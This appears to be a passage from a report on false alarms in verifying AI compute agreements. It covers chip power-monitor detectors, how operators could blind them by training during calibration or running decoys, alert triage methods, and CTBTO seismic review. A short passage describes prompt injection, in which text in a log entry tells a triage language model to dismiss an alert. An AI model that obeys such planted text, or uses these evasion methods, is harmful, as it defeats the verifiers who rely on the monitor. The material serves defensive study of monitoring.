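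These results are encouraging, but the false-alarm rate is uncertain. The chip ran inference for only 29 minutes of the 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. The monitor raised no false alarms during inference, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would add up to more than 1,100 an hour at a facility with 10,000 chips, if each had its own monitor. The disguises were also fixed in advance, and a real operator could adapt them to the detector.

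A high score means only that the chip is doing something unlike the declared work. In Kimpson's experiments, hidden training, openly run training and non-AI programs all scored in the same narrow range, so a higher score does not make training more likely. The score therefore cannot be used as a likelihood ratio in the cost-based rule. During undeclared non-AI work, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. If the agreement bans undeclared work, these alarms are correct, but the verifier still has to find out whether the operator was training a model or had forgotten to declare a simulation.

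### Loud and silent failures

The quality of the reference limits how well the detector can perform. Kimpson tested what happens when the reference is incomplete or contains training, and identified which of the resulting failures a verifier would notice.

| Fitted to | Threshold set on | Hidden training | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idling | Decode, idling | All 188 episodes caught | One in 8.8 hours |
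| Decode | Decode | Alarm already on at the start of 164 of the 188 episodes | On for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idling | All 188 episodes missed | None |
| Decode, prefill, idling | Decode, idling and 18 windows of training | One kind of hidden training missed completely | None |

Suppose the inspectors forget to record the chip while it is idle. The detector then has no recordings of idling and gives it high scores, so the alarm is on nearly all the time the chip is idle. This makes the monitor useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong, so Kimpson calls it a loud failure.

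In the third row, Kimpson still fits the detector without idle windows, but the recordings that set the threshold include them. Their high scores raise the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. The monitor then misses every episode and raises no alarm on the declared work either, so from the outside it looks like a working monitor.

If the alarm keeps sounding while the chip is idle, the inspector should refit the detector with idle recordings included, so that it learns to give idling a low score. Adding those recordings only to the set used to choose the threshold would also stop the false alarms, but it would raise the threshold so high that the detector would miss training, with no sign that it had failed.

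An operator can deliberately cause a silent failure by training a model while the verifier is making the recordings used to set the threshold. Kimpson added 18 windows of training (a minute and a half) to the 340 windows (about half an hour) that set the threshold. He then retested the detector on a run in which training and inference used the chip simultaneously, and it flagged none of the windows, although it had flagged all of them before.

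Eighteen windows of training are enough to hide the run because the verifier sets the threshold so that 5% of the recorded windows score above it. Eighteen of 358 windows is just over 5%, so once these windows contain training, the threshold falls among the training scores. A stricter limit on false alarms makes this attack easier. If the verifier wants only 1% of declared windows above the threshold, four windows of training are enough to hide the same run.

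The recordings used to fit the detector can also include training. When Kimpson added 50 windows of training to the 680 windows of declared work, the detector learned to accept them and flagged no windows of a separate full fine-tuning run, which updates all of a model's parameters. It still caught all of a lighter kind of fine-tuning. This suggests that if an agreement permits some fine-tuning, which the operator declares and the verifier records in good faith, the detector might also accept prohibited training of the same kind.

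### Positive controls

A verifier can check for silent failures by running a positive control, which is work known to be training, and seeing whether the monitor flags it. Kimpson's working monitor flagged 100% of undisguised training. The monitor that had missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17% of it, so a single control run would have revealed the failure.

The same control would not have revealed the 18 added windows. With those windows in the calibration recordings, the monitor missed the hidden run completely but still flagged more than 99.6% of open training, so a verifier who tested only with open training would conclude that it worked. Open training differs so much from the declared work that it scored above even the raised threshold. The hidden run shared the chip with ordinary inference, scored slightly lower and fell below the threshold.

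Kimpson therefore recommends controls that resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training would. The verifier can include training in short bursts, or training mixed with different amounts of inference. But the verifier can only test disguises they have thought of, which brings back part of the problem that fitting the detector only to declared work was meant to avoid. A slightly higher threshold could also miss part of the hidden run, whose lowest score was only 0.03 above the threshold of 0.629 even with a complete reference.

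Kimpson also recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, to make sure that nobody trains during them, and spread them over several days. A detector he fitted to about four minutes of one decode run flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, although the declared work was the same. With such a poor reference, false alarms could discredit the monitor even if the operator ran no decoys.

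### Adding up evidence over time

A single window gives weak evidence, but training a large model takes days or months. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tested a way to combine a whole day of five-minute windows from their simulated facility meter into one decision. This kind of sequential test lets the verifier look at the result after every window and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It works as follows:

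1. Compare the window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows from facilities that comply. The window's p-value is (1 + the number of those windows that score at least as high) ÷ 5,001.
2. Convert the p-value into an e-value, which is 1 ÷ (2 × the square root of the p-value).
3. Multiply together the e-values of all windows so far.
4. Raise an alarm if the product exceeds 1,000.

| p-value of the window | e-value |
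|---|---|
| 100% (lowest score) | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.7 |
| 25% | 1 |
| 1% | 5 |
| 0.02% (higher than all 5,000) | 35 |

Each e-value is like the payout of a fair bet against the operator's compliance. If the operator complies, a one-unit bet returns one unit on average, though three windows in four return less. The verifier starts with one unit and bets the full balance on each new window. In a fair game, the chance that the balance ever reaches 1,000 units is at most one in 1,000, however long the game lasts. If the verifier raises an alarm only when the balance reaches 1,000 units, the chance of ever raising a false alarm about a compliant facility is therefore at most 0.1%.

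In the simulation, the test raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 compliant days, or 0.15%, which is consistent with the 0.1% bound for a sample of that size. In the invented network of 1,000 facilities, the bound would allow about one false alarm in total, compared with 2,880 a day if analysts had to check every window above the threshold.

The test also catches training that is hard to see in any single window. Three windows that score higher than 99% of compliant ones give a product of 125, and two more take it past 1,000. Kimpson and colleagues tested it on two disguises that vary the work in each training step, simulating 200 day-long runs with each. It caught every run with the weaker disguise within six hours. With the stronger disguise, which needed 93% more computation, it caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. In 25 of the 200 runs with this disguise, the product did not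 tend to grow, so the test would not have caught them however long it ran.

The bound holds only if compliant facilities resemble the simulated ones and a high score in one window does not make a high score in the next more likely. Random noise meets the second condition, since a chance high score is soon followed by low ones that shrink the product. Waiting longer therefore helps the verifier tell noise from training.

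A persistent decoy breaks both conditions. If every window scores higher than 99% of simulated compliant windows, the product passes 1,000 after five windows, or 25 minutes, and keeps growing. More data only strengthens the evidence that the facility's power use differs from ordinary inference, which it does. Legitimate prefill servers might have the same effect. The 50 decoy facilities would now raise 50 alarms instead of 14,400 a day, but, as with grouping alerts by facility, the verifier still wouldn't know which facility to inspect.

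Kimpson and colleagues advise a verifier to calibrate the test on each facility's own power readings from times without training. This should prevent most false alarms from honest facilities with unusual work, but an operator could run decoys during the calibration. The sequential test resists this better than the chip monitor, which 5% of training was enough to blind. Suppose decoys and training score alike, and higher than everything else. If decoys fill 5% of the calibration windows, the product still more than triples in a typical window of training. It stops growing only when decoys fill about two-thirds of the calibration windows. But a facility that openly did work that scores like training most of the time would reach that share without cheating. The test could not detect training there, so the verifier would need another method, such as random checks.

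## Choosing which alerts to investigate

Even after a verifier sets the thresholds, there may be far more alerts than people can check. *Cutting the Fuse* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates from experience that a ten-person security team can handle about 300 alerts a day, while a typical large organisation receives thousands. Treaty alerts could take longer to check. If each took half an hour, ten analysts could check 160 a day, but the invented network of 1,000 facilities produces about 2,880 false alerts a day even without decoys.

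A designer has several ways to shorten the queue or choose from it, and each copes with some floods better than others.

| Method | Flood it can absorb | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Merging duplicates | One alert repeated many times | The attacker varies the alerts, or hides a real one among identical copies |
| Grouping by source | Many alerts from a few sources | The attacker uses many sources |
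| Adding up risk per source | Minor false alarms scattered over many sources | Harmless sources build up more risk than the guilty one |
| Ranking | Large numbers of low-scoring alerts | Decoys fill the top of the list |
| Independent confirmation | False alarms that only one sensor picks up | Decoys set off every sensor, or the violator hides from one |
| Random checks | Decoys that outrank the real alert | The flood makes any single check unlikely, or the violation ends quickly |

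### Merging duplicates and grouping by source

The simplest step is to merge alerts that share a rule, a source and a target within a short time. A faulty sensor that raises the same alert every five minutes then adds one item to the queue over a day instead of 288. But Stick gave its forged attacks random source addresses, so the alerts it triggered would not have counted as duplicates. A looser definition of a duplicate would merge those too, but it could also merge a real attack with the forged ones. The software should therefore keep the original records so that an analyst can reopen a merged item.

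Grouping by source goes further, because it combines different alerts about the same computer, user or facility. In the invented network, it turns the 14,400 daily alerts from 50 decoy facilities into 50 cases. This works well against a flood from a few sources, but someone who controls many facilities can add more.

Many programs also try to group alerts from the same attack. They often use a provenance graph, a map of which programs started which others and which files each one touched. Ndichu and colleagues count 30 studies of this kind of grouping among the 87 at the core of their survey. One program, NoDoze, cut the size of the graph by more than 99%, and another, DEPCOMM, by 97.5%. However, none of the 30 studies tested its method in a working SOC. Of the 11 that the survey describes individually, nine used the same family of test data, from the American defence research agency DARPA.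 Ndichu and colleagues also warn that summarising the graph may obscure a rare attack path.

Wu and colleagues built ProvX to show analysts which part of a graph to read first. It looks for the smallest set of links whose removal would change the detector's verdict from malicious to harmless. On DARPA data, it found at best just over 70% of the real attack steps. Removing the links it chose changed the verdict for 46% of alerts on average. This measures what the detector relies on, and Wu and colleagues caution that cutting the same links on a real computer might not stop the attack. They also argue that attackers can rename a file but can't easily change the chain of causes their attack needs. That makes an attack harder to disguise as harmless work, but it doesn't help against a decoy workload, which has its own real chain of causes.

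Another program, DeepCASE, groups similar sequences of events, and analysts judge each group instead of each event. Ndichu and colleagues report that it cut analysts' work by about 90% in a test that included real company data. They add that an attacker could in theory defeat it by injecting events, presumably to get an attack into a group that analysts already dismissed.

Grouping alerts in any way carries a risk, because an analyst can close many alerts with one explanation. An analyst who finds that permitted fine-tuning caused a facility's alert at noon may close all of the facility's alerts from that day, including those caused by secret training at midnight. Investigating a few randomly chosen alerts from each group makes this harder to exploit.

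### Adding up risk

Some alerts are too minor to investigate alone but worrying in combination. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a PDF reader that crashes, a new user account and a lot of outgoing data. If all three occur on one computer within a day, malware may have got in and started to steal files. In risk-based alerting, software adds up the risk from all alerts about a computer or user, and notifies an analyst only when the total passes a limit. The method is popular with users of the security software Splunk. One organisation reported 80% fewer alerts and another reported an 800-fold reduction, but Uetz and colleagues found no systematic test of the method.

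The CATS software turns the method into a ranking, so that analysts can start at the top and stop when they run out of time. It scores each alert on five grounds. Tests on eight sets of alerts from five computer environments measured its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random order, and 1 is perfect.

| An alert ranks higher if | Average AUROC | Worst of the eight datasets |
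|---|---|---|
| Its rule has a high severity level | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Many alerts concern the same source within a minute | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Many different kinds of alert concern the same source within an hour | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| It is of a kind that was rare that day | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| It does not recur at regular intervals | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| All five, as a weighted average | 0.92 | 0.73 |

In the last row, each dataset was ranked with weights averaged from the other seven, so the result doesn't depend on fitting the weights to the test data. The variety of alerts had the largest weight, averaging 44%. Rarity did badly on several datasets, probably because some attacks set off the same alert thousands of times.

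One dataset contained 44 true alerts among 9,186. The combined ranking put 43 of them in the top tenth, while a ranking by severity would have put about 29 there. In a second dataset, with 51 true alerts among 1,819, the combined ranking put 50 in the top tenth, compared with about eight for severity. Analysts would still have to open about 919 alerts in the first dataset to find the 43 true ones. True alerts would make up a little under 5% of those they opened, up from 0.5% of the full dataset.

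The best results also require a delay, because the software scores each alert using the alerts that come after it as well as those before it. With a one-hour window, that means waiting half an hour. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75, barely better than ranking by severity. The wait could matter a lot during a break-in, though it would make little difference to a verifier looking for months of training.

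Only one of the eight datasets contained a company's real everyday activity, and even there the researchers simulated the attack. They did not test the ranking with analysts or against attackers who knew how it worked.

The method might also be harder to use under an AI agreement. The variety of alerts was the best single sign of an attack, but a facility with one power meter and one detector produces only one kind of alert. A verifier would then rely more on the number of alerts, and a facility that runs decoys all day can easily produce as many alerts as a facility that trains in secret. The verifier could restore some variety by adding sensors that measure different things.

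### When decoys outrank the real alert

Uetz and colleagues mention two ways to exploit a risk ranking. An attacker could leave long gaps between the steps of an attack so that the alerts never fall within the same window, or could launch a conspicuous attack on a web server while quietly moving through another part of the network. They argue that such a diversion works equally well without a ranking, so it is no reason to abandon the ranking.

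A ranking that works very well on ordinary noise can be worse than choosing alerts at random when an attacker can imitate high-scoring alerts, as Patton and colleagues did with Snort. Suppose analysts check the 100 highest-ranked of 1,000 alerts each day, including a real attack ranked 50th. If the attacker adds 100 decoys that score higher, the real alert drops to 150th and the analysts miss it. If they instead chose 100 of the 1,100 alerts at random, they would have about a 9% chance of checking the real one.

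A ranking can also help an attacker who sends no decoys. If he knows that analysts rarely get beyond the most severe alerts, he can choose a method of attack that triggers only a minor alert. A ranking is most useful when most of the noise is accidental and scores low. A verifier who uses one should reserve some checks for lower-ranked alerts.

### Waiting for confirmation

Some police forces follow a policy called verified response, sending officers to a burglar alarm only after a person at the site or a camera has confirmed that something is wrong. Salt Lake City adopted this policy in December 2000, and its police department reported that officers went to about 90% fewer burglar alarms. Most of that drop follows directly from the policy, because officers no longer went to unconfirmed alarms. The drop indicates how much police time the city saved, but not whether more burglars got away.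 To find that out, someone would have to compare the city's burglaries and arrests with those in similar cities that kept sending officers to unconfirmed alarms.

Owners, guards or alarm companies now have to do the checking. That is reasonable for burglar alarms, since a shop owner normally wants the police to catch the burglar. But under a treaty, the site operator may be the one breaking the rules, so the confirmation has to come from something he doesn't control.

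A second sensor could provide it. Suppose each of the 1,000 facilities had up to three different sensors with unrelated errors, and each sensor flagged 96% of training windows and 1% of harmless ones.

| Rule for raising an alert | False alerts per day | Training windows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor is enough | 2,880 | 96% |
| Two sensors must agree | 29 | 92% |
| Two out of three must agree | 86 | 99.5% |

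Requiring two sensors to agree removes 99% of the false alerts and lowers detection by only about four percentage points. With a third sensor, and still requiring any two to agree, the verifier detects more training than with one sensor and has 97% fewer false alerts. If one of the three fails, the verifier can keep using the other two under the stricter rule that both must agree.

An operator can make the two sensors' errors related. For instance, a decoy that discards its training updates would set off both a power meter and a probe on the chip's supply cables. The second sensor helps most if it measures something the decoy doesn't reproduce, such as the energy of the radiation in the case of ports.

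The operator can also exploit a rule that two sensors must agree, because he then has to hide from only one of them, much as a burglar can turn off the lights so that the camera confirms nothing. Under a two-out-of-three rule, he has to hide from two. With either rule, a verifier should not treat an unconfirmed alert as a false one. Unconfirmed alerts can wait at a lower priority, with some chance that an analyst will check them anyway.

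### Checking a random share

When no ranking or second sensor can separate real alerts from decoys, analysts can choose at random which alerts to check. Suppose 1,000 equally suspicious alerts arrive each day, one of them real, and analysts check 100. The real alert has a 10% chance of being checked. If the activity behind it continues to cause one alert a day and each day's draw is independent, the chance that analysts have checked at least one real alert after *n* days is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% after 10 days and 96% after 30.

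If the activity lasts only one day, the chance stays at 10%. The verifier could leave unchecked alerts in the draw, but the pool would then grow by 900 alerts a day, and an alert from the first day would still have only a 27% chance of being checked within ten days. Random checks therefore work much better against long violations, such as training a large model, than against short ones, such as stealing a file.

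Reviewers can also miss a real case when they check it. If they recognise 79% of real cases, as the analysts tested by Moosmann and colleagues did, the chance of discovery is about 8% a day and 92% over 30 days. This assumes that their mistakes are independent too. If every reviewer falls for the same disguise every time, more checks won't help.

Decoys make a random draw less likely to pick a real alert, though they cannot push it to the bottom of the list. With 9,000 extra alerts, the real one has a 1% chance of being checked each day and a 26% chance over 30 days. The verifier can limit this effect by drawing facilities instead of alerts, so that a facility gets one entry whether it raised one alert or 288. In the invented network with decoys, 51 facilities raise alerts almost constantly. Analysts who checked five facilities a day without repeats would check them all in 11 days, but an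 operator who knew the analysts would not return could start training after their visit. If every facility stays in the draw, each has about a 10% chance of being checked every day, even if it was just checked.

Random checks may also deter violations, even if the daily chance of discovery is low. Suppose a violation is worth *G* to the operator if nobody discovers it and brings a penalty *P* if someone does. With a 10% chance of discovery, the violation isn't worthwhile if 0.1 × *P* is greater than 0.9 × *G*, that is, if the penalty is more than nine times the gain. The verifier must be able to impose such a penalty, which depends on politics rather than on how it chooses alerts.

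### Weighting the draw

Game theorists choose which alerts to investigate at random, but with unequal chances. If every alert had the same chance, serious violations would get no more attention than minor ones. Violators would know which alerts nobody would check if investigators followed a fixed ranking.

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (2017), Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues treated the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds to it. The defender has a limited budget for investigations and decides how to prioritise different types of alert. The attacker knows this policy and chooses an attack that is unlikely to be investigated. They tested the method on artificial data and on alerts from a hospital's medical records system.

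A small invented game with the same structure shows how this works.

- **The players** are a verifier and an operator who plans one violation.
- **The budget** is 100 checks a day, for 100 strong alerts and 100 weak ones.
- **The operator's choice** is between training openly, which is worth 10 points to him and causes a strong alert, and disguised training, which is slower, worth 8 points and causes a weak alert. If the verifier checks his alert, he gains nothing. The verifier loses whatever he gains.
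- **What the operator knows** is the number of alerts and the chance that each type gets a check, but not which alerts the day's draw will pick.

| Verifier's rule | Strong alerts checked | Weak alerts checked | Operator's best choice | His expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong alerts first | 100% | 0% | Disguised training | 8 |
| Equal chances | 50% | 50% | Open training | 5 |
| Best weighted draw | 56% | 44% | Either | 4.4 |

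The verifier's best draw makes both kinds of training equally profitable for the operator. If one were more profitable, the operator would choose it, and the verifier could do better by moving some checks to it. If *s* and *w* are the chances that strong and weak alerts get a check, equal profit requires 10 × (1 − *s*) = 8 × (1 − *w*). The budget requires *s* + *w* = 1, so *s* = 5/9 and *w* = 4/9.

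The weighted draw nearly halves the operator's gain compared with the fixed ranking, but a flood can undo most of the benefit. If he adds 800 weak false alerts, the verifier's best draw covers 27% of strong alerts and 8% of weak ones, and his expected gain rises to 7.3. If he adds 800 strong ones instead, the verifier does best to use all 100 checks on strong alerts, but this covers only 11% of them, and the gain rises to 8.9. Random choice keeps the operator from knowing which alerts will go unchecked, but the verifier still has only 100 checks. It also fails if he can find out the result of the draw before he acts, for instance by bribing a member of staff.

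Other models are more realistic. *Don't Bury Your Head in Warnings* (Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, 2017) assigns alerts to analysts with different skills. It proves that finding the best assignment is computationally hard in general, and develops faster methods that give nearly optimal results. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2020) assumes a more dangerous attacker, who knows the current state of the detection system as well as the policy. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to find strategies for both sides, and tests the results on fraud and intrusion data.

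A verifier using these methods has to estimate how much the other side would gain from each violation. This is difficult, but even rough estimates should work better than a fixed ranking that gives some alerts no chance of being checked.

### Protecting an inspection from interruptions

Choosing the right alert is no use if the analyst abandons it halfway. Huang and Zhu model this problem for industrial plants, where new alerts keep arriving while an operator examines an old one. Their "informational denial-of-service" attack works as follows:

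1. The attacker sends a random sequence of feints and real attacks. Each causes an alert with a label that gives its source and apparent importance. The label is a clue to whether the attack is real, but an unreliable one.
2. The operator opens one alert at a time. Every alert that arrives in the meantime adds to his stress. Once there are too many, he works less efficiently and needs longer to reach a decision.
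3. If he has enough effective time, he can usually dismiss a feint or pass a real attack to a colleague. If he switches to a newer alert first, the old one goes back into the queue undecided.
4. To prevent this, software makes the next few alerts less noticeable whenever he opens one, for example by removing the sound or using a paler colour. He can still switch to them, but they are less likely to distract him.

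In a simplified version of the model, the operator always switches to the next alert he notices, and the software hides the next *m* alerts from him completely. If alerts arrive at random at an average rate *β* and an inspection takes time *d*, the chance that he has enough time to finish is

e^(−*βd*) × [1 + *βd* + (*βd*)²/2! + … + (*βd*)^*m*/*m*!]

This is the probability that no more than *m* alerts arrive during the inspection. For example, if an alert arrives every 10 seconds on average and an inspection takes 20 seconds, *βd* is 2.

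| Alerts hidden | Chance of having enough time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 3 | 86% |

The formula depends on *β* and *d* only through their product, *βd*. An attacker can therefore do the same damage by sending feints twice as fast or by making them twice as hard to recognize.

But one of the hidden alerts may be real, so Huang and Zhu charged the software $300 for each alert that the operator leaves undecided or unopened, and let it learn how many to play down. In their main simulation, the best policy was to play down three alerts after each one the operator opened, the most they allowed. This reduced the expected loss by 16% to 20%, depending on the label. In an earlier version of the work, *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021), Huang and Zhu also found that some deliberate inattention gave the lowest risk.

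The benefit shrinks in the floods that would worry a defender most. When a feint cost a tenth as much as a real attack and feints made up more than 80% of the total, the policy no longer reduced the loss. (Elsewhere in the paper, Huang and Zhu write that the policy always reduces the loss, which contradicts this result.) This happens because, at 80% feints, the attacker's assumed budget covers about 24,000 attacks a day, or one every 3.6 seconds, while the operator needs 15 to 20 seconds to inspect a real attack. Silencing some alerts protects his concentration but doesn't give him time to read them all. When a feint cost half as much as a real attack, the most damaging mixture was about half feints and half real attacks.

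All of this comes from simulations. The arrival times, inspection times and costs are assumptions based on published work and salaries, and the relation between stress and efficiency comes from a 1908 experiment on learning. The simulations varied the speed and mixture of attacks but did not include an attacker who knew the rule. Such an attacker might send a feint and follow it immediately with the real attack, hoping that the software would give the second alert a lower priority.

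A treaty verifier has less need for such software, because an inspection may take half an hour while a violation may last months. A supervisor can give an analyst one case at a time.

### Triage by machine learning and language models

Software can also learn from analysts' past decisions which alerts to close. There is plenty of evidence for this, but most of it comes from artificial tests. Of the 87 core studies in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues, 65 used public benchmarks or realistic simulations and 13 used more limited evidence. Only nine involved real SOC data or a working deployment, and Ndichu and colleagues disclose that they helped write four of those nine.

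Some results from real organisations are very good. One program for screening alerts recognised 99.6% of the most critical ones at a single company and wrongly flagged only 0.001% of harmless ones. Another system more than halved false positives. According to the survey, operational filters typically have to keep the share of real attacks they suppress below 2%.

A low error rate may be misleading if the errors are not random. In the invented network, the secret facility causes about 276 true alerts a day, so a filter that dropped 2% of them at random would do no harm. But if the filter has learned that alerts from this facility are harmless, it may drop all of them. Filters trained in one organisation also tend to do badly in another, and only one of the 87 studies tested its method in more than one environment. Poor performance in a new setting would be a serious problem for a new treaty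 body, which would have no past decisions of its own to train a filter on.

Language models can also help by explaining an alert or writing up an investigation. In a 2025 field study, 45 SOC analysts sent GPT-4 3,090 queries over ten months, or about seven per analyst a month. They mostly asked it to explain or write commands and to draft or edit text, and left important decisions to people. The study didn't measure whether their decisions improved. In a 2023 Microsoft trial with 149 novices, those with the company's security assistant were 26% faster and 7% more accurate than those without it. But Microsoft was testing its own product, and the participants knew whether they had the assistant. Both studies used GPT-4, so they may understate what newer models can do.

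Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring how much capacity a team gains from AI by more than the model's speed. They divide the time a manual investigation takes by the total time with AI, which includes running the model, checking its answer, switching between tools and doing the remaining work. Suppose a manual investigation takes 30 minutes. If the model needs one minute, and the analyst spends ten checking its answer, two switching between tools and seven on the rest, the total is 20 minutes. The team can then handle one and a half times as many alerts, but the 50 decoy facilities multiply the number of alerts by about six.

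To keep up with such a flood, the software would have to close alerts without a person reading them, which would make its errors matter much more. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work. Their survey also found few tests against an adversary who adapts to the software. In one of these tests, R-CAID, a program that groups events by root cause, had an AUROC of 0.94 against an attacker who knew how it worked, compared with 0.99 in ordinary conditions. This result is encouraging, but R-CAID analyses provenance graphs, and the survey found hardly any such tests of software that ranks alerts or uses language models.

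Language models have a particular weakness because an adversary may have written part of their input. A file name or log entry could contain an instruction to treat the alert as harmless, and the model might follow it. This is called prompt injection, and the survey lists protection against it as an urgent need. None of the language-model benchmarks the survey reviews measures how accurately a model sorts real alerts or how well analysts' tools resist prompt injection.

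The danger would be greater under an AI agreement, because the operator would write much of the text that explains an alert, such as job names, declarations of planned work and answers to inspectors' questions. Power readings can't contain written instructions, but the operator can also influence them by running decoys. A cautious verifier could let a model raise an alert's priority, summarise the evidence or suggest questions, but not let it close an alert based on text the operator supplied.

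If the verifier lets software close alerts, people should recheck a random sample. If they recheck about 300 and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the software wrongly closes fewer than 1% of alerts. But random sampling is much better for measuring ordinary errors than for finding one hidden violation. If the software closes 900 alerts a day, one of them real, and people recheck 30, they have about a 3% chance of finding it that day. The verifier can learn more by planting positive controls, such as disguised training with a misleading explanation, and counting how many the software closes.

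## How arms-control monitoring has coped with false alarms

Since 1999, analysts at the CTBTO's International Data Centre in Vienna have checked daily lists of possible events from the network used to detect nuclear tests. Their false alarms come from earthquakes, industry and software errors, so their experience is mainly evidence about accidental noise. It includes one sudden flood, after the 2011 earthquake in Japan.

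### How automatic lists become a reviewed bulletin

CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes the process:

1. Software examines the data from each station, picks out signals that might come from an event, and records their time, size and direction.
2. Other software groups signals from different stations that could have the same source. It produces a first list of events within an hour, a second within four hours and a third within six, each using more data.
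3. Analysts review every event in the third list. They discard events that never happened, correct the locations of real ones, separate events that the software has merged, and search for events it has missed.
4. The confirmed events go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Screening software then removes those that look natural from a separate list of potentially suspicious events.

Most of these events are earthquakes. The software can mistakenly combine unrelated signals into an event that never happened, and analysts are there to catch these errors. A correctly detected earthquake is still a false alarm for anyone looking for a nuclear test, and the screening software handles those.

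The third list is short enough for people to read in full. Qorbani, Wang and colleagues count 1.27 million events in it between June 1999 and May 2023, or about 145 a day (*25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*). By comparison, people at the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied faced about 13,800 alerts a day.

According to CTBTO, review by analysts cuts the number of events roughly in half. Analysts saved 945,000 events, of which 760,000 met the stricter criteria for the bulletin. The saved total is only 26% lower than the number the software had listed, but it includes events that the software missed and analysts added. Wang, Bittner and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts*, found that added events made up 27% of saved events between 2010 and 2022 by one method of counting, and 36%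 by another. If those shares hold for the whole period, analysts discarded between 46% and 52% of the automatic events, which agrees with CTBTO's figure.

The first list is less reliable. Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues compared 587,407 of its events from 2013 to 2023 with the events that analysts saved, and found no match for more than 58% of them (*Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, 2026).

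Analysts add about 36 events a day, most of them small. Wang and colleagues describe a larger one, of magnitude 4.4, near the coast of Chile. Eight seismic stations recorded it, and it appeared in the software's first list but not the second or third. The software had misidentified the type of wave at all but one of the stations. It often made this error at one Bolivian station, where analysts had identified 1,913 arrivals of a particular wave from earlier events in the area and the software had given only 130 that label. Analysts therefore have to find missed events as well as discard false ones, and a reviewer who saw only the software's final list would have missed the Chilean event.

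### What machine learning changed

The centre's older grouping software, Global Association, relies on rules of thumb. NET-VISA, the machine-learning program that the centre has used as a scanner since 2018, searches for the set of events that would best explain all the signals. Its model includes the chances that a signal is only noise and that a station fails to detect a real event. The program keeps adjusting its list of events as long as the changes make the list more probable. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reported that NET-VISA missed 60% fewer events than Global Association, and described it as the proposed replacement.

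NET-VISA has not fully taken over that role. Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, still recommend building it into the automatic processing. Scanning with NET-VISA and other tools adds about 17% of the events in the final bulletin. NET-VISA has therefore so far mainly helped analysts find more real events, rather than reducing the number of false ones they have to review.

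This makes the bulletin more complete but can add work for analysts. Qorbani and colleagues say that better stations and tools, including NET-VISA, have greatly increased the number of events to analyse, while the number of analysts has grown only slightly. At least 20% of the workload is beyond the team's capacity, and it often needs two outside helpers.

Cohen and colleagues tried to identify false events directly. When analysts judge an event, they consider the stations that recorded nothing, because if a station should have picked up an earthquake of that size at that distance and didn't, the earthquake probably never happened. The automatic grouping doesn't take these silent stations into account. Cohen and colleagues estimated each station's chance of detecting a given event and measured how well the observed signals and silences fitted those estimates. They then tested several classifiers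 on 61,658 events from a later year.

| Information given to the classifier | Type of classifier | False events rejected while keeping 95% of valid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, magnitude and counts of stations | Logistic regression | 30% |
| The same, plus the fit of signals and silences | Logistic regression | 59% |
| The same, plus which stations were active and detected the event | Random forest | 72% |

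If the test year had the same share of false events as the full dataset, the random forest would remove about 71 false events a day and lose three or four valid ones. Cohen and colleagues note that missing a valid event is much worse than reviewing a false one, so it would be safer to use the score to help analysts than to delete events automatically. A companion paper, *Improved Automatic Seismic Bulletins Via Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores for Classification*, reports that when analysts kept an event with a low score, the score often helped to diagnose a problem in the data.

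Cohen and colleagues left an event's location out of the final decision, even though including it might have improved accuracy. If the classifier learned that events in some region were usually false, a country could use that region to avoid detection. The classifier still uses location indirectly, because location affects which stations should have detected the event. The designer of an AI monitor could apply the same rule to a facility's name or its history of false alarms.

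### Screening out earthquakes

The screening software uses physical differences between earthquakes and explosions. An event far deeper than anyone could place a bomb must be natural. Explosions also tend to send stronger waves through the Earth's interior than earthquakes with surface waves of the same strength.

Only about a third of the events in the bulletin fail to make the suspicious list. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, give these typical shares, based on 2012 to 2024:

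| Result of screening | Share of reviewed events |
|---|---|
| Screened out as natural or non-nuclear | 32% |
| Not considered, because the magnitude is below 3.5 | 35% |
| Too little data to decide | 19% |
| Examined but not screened out | 14% |

The last group comes to about 14 events a day. The software also keeps small and poorly recorded events on the "suspicious" list, so that no event is cleared merely for lack of evidence. As a result, the list contains about 68% of all reviewed events. Few users seem to rely on it. The full bulletin has 117 subscriptions and the screened one has 15, a gap that Villagrán and colleagues think may reflect less interest in the screened version.

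The software also compares two kinds of wave recorded near an event, but doesn't use the result. A working group decided against using it because doing so might screen out an explosion. The treaty organisation therefore accepted more false alarms to avoid missing an explosion. It can do this because governments do the final sorting and because announced nuclear tests are rare. North Korea, the only country to announce any since the bulletins began, has announced six, which is fewer than one per 100,000 reviewed events.

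### The aftershocks of 2011

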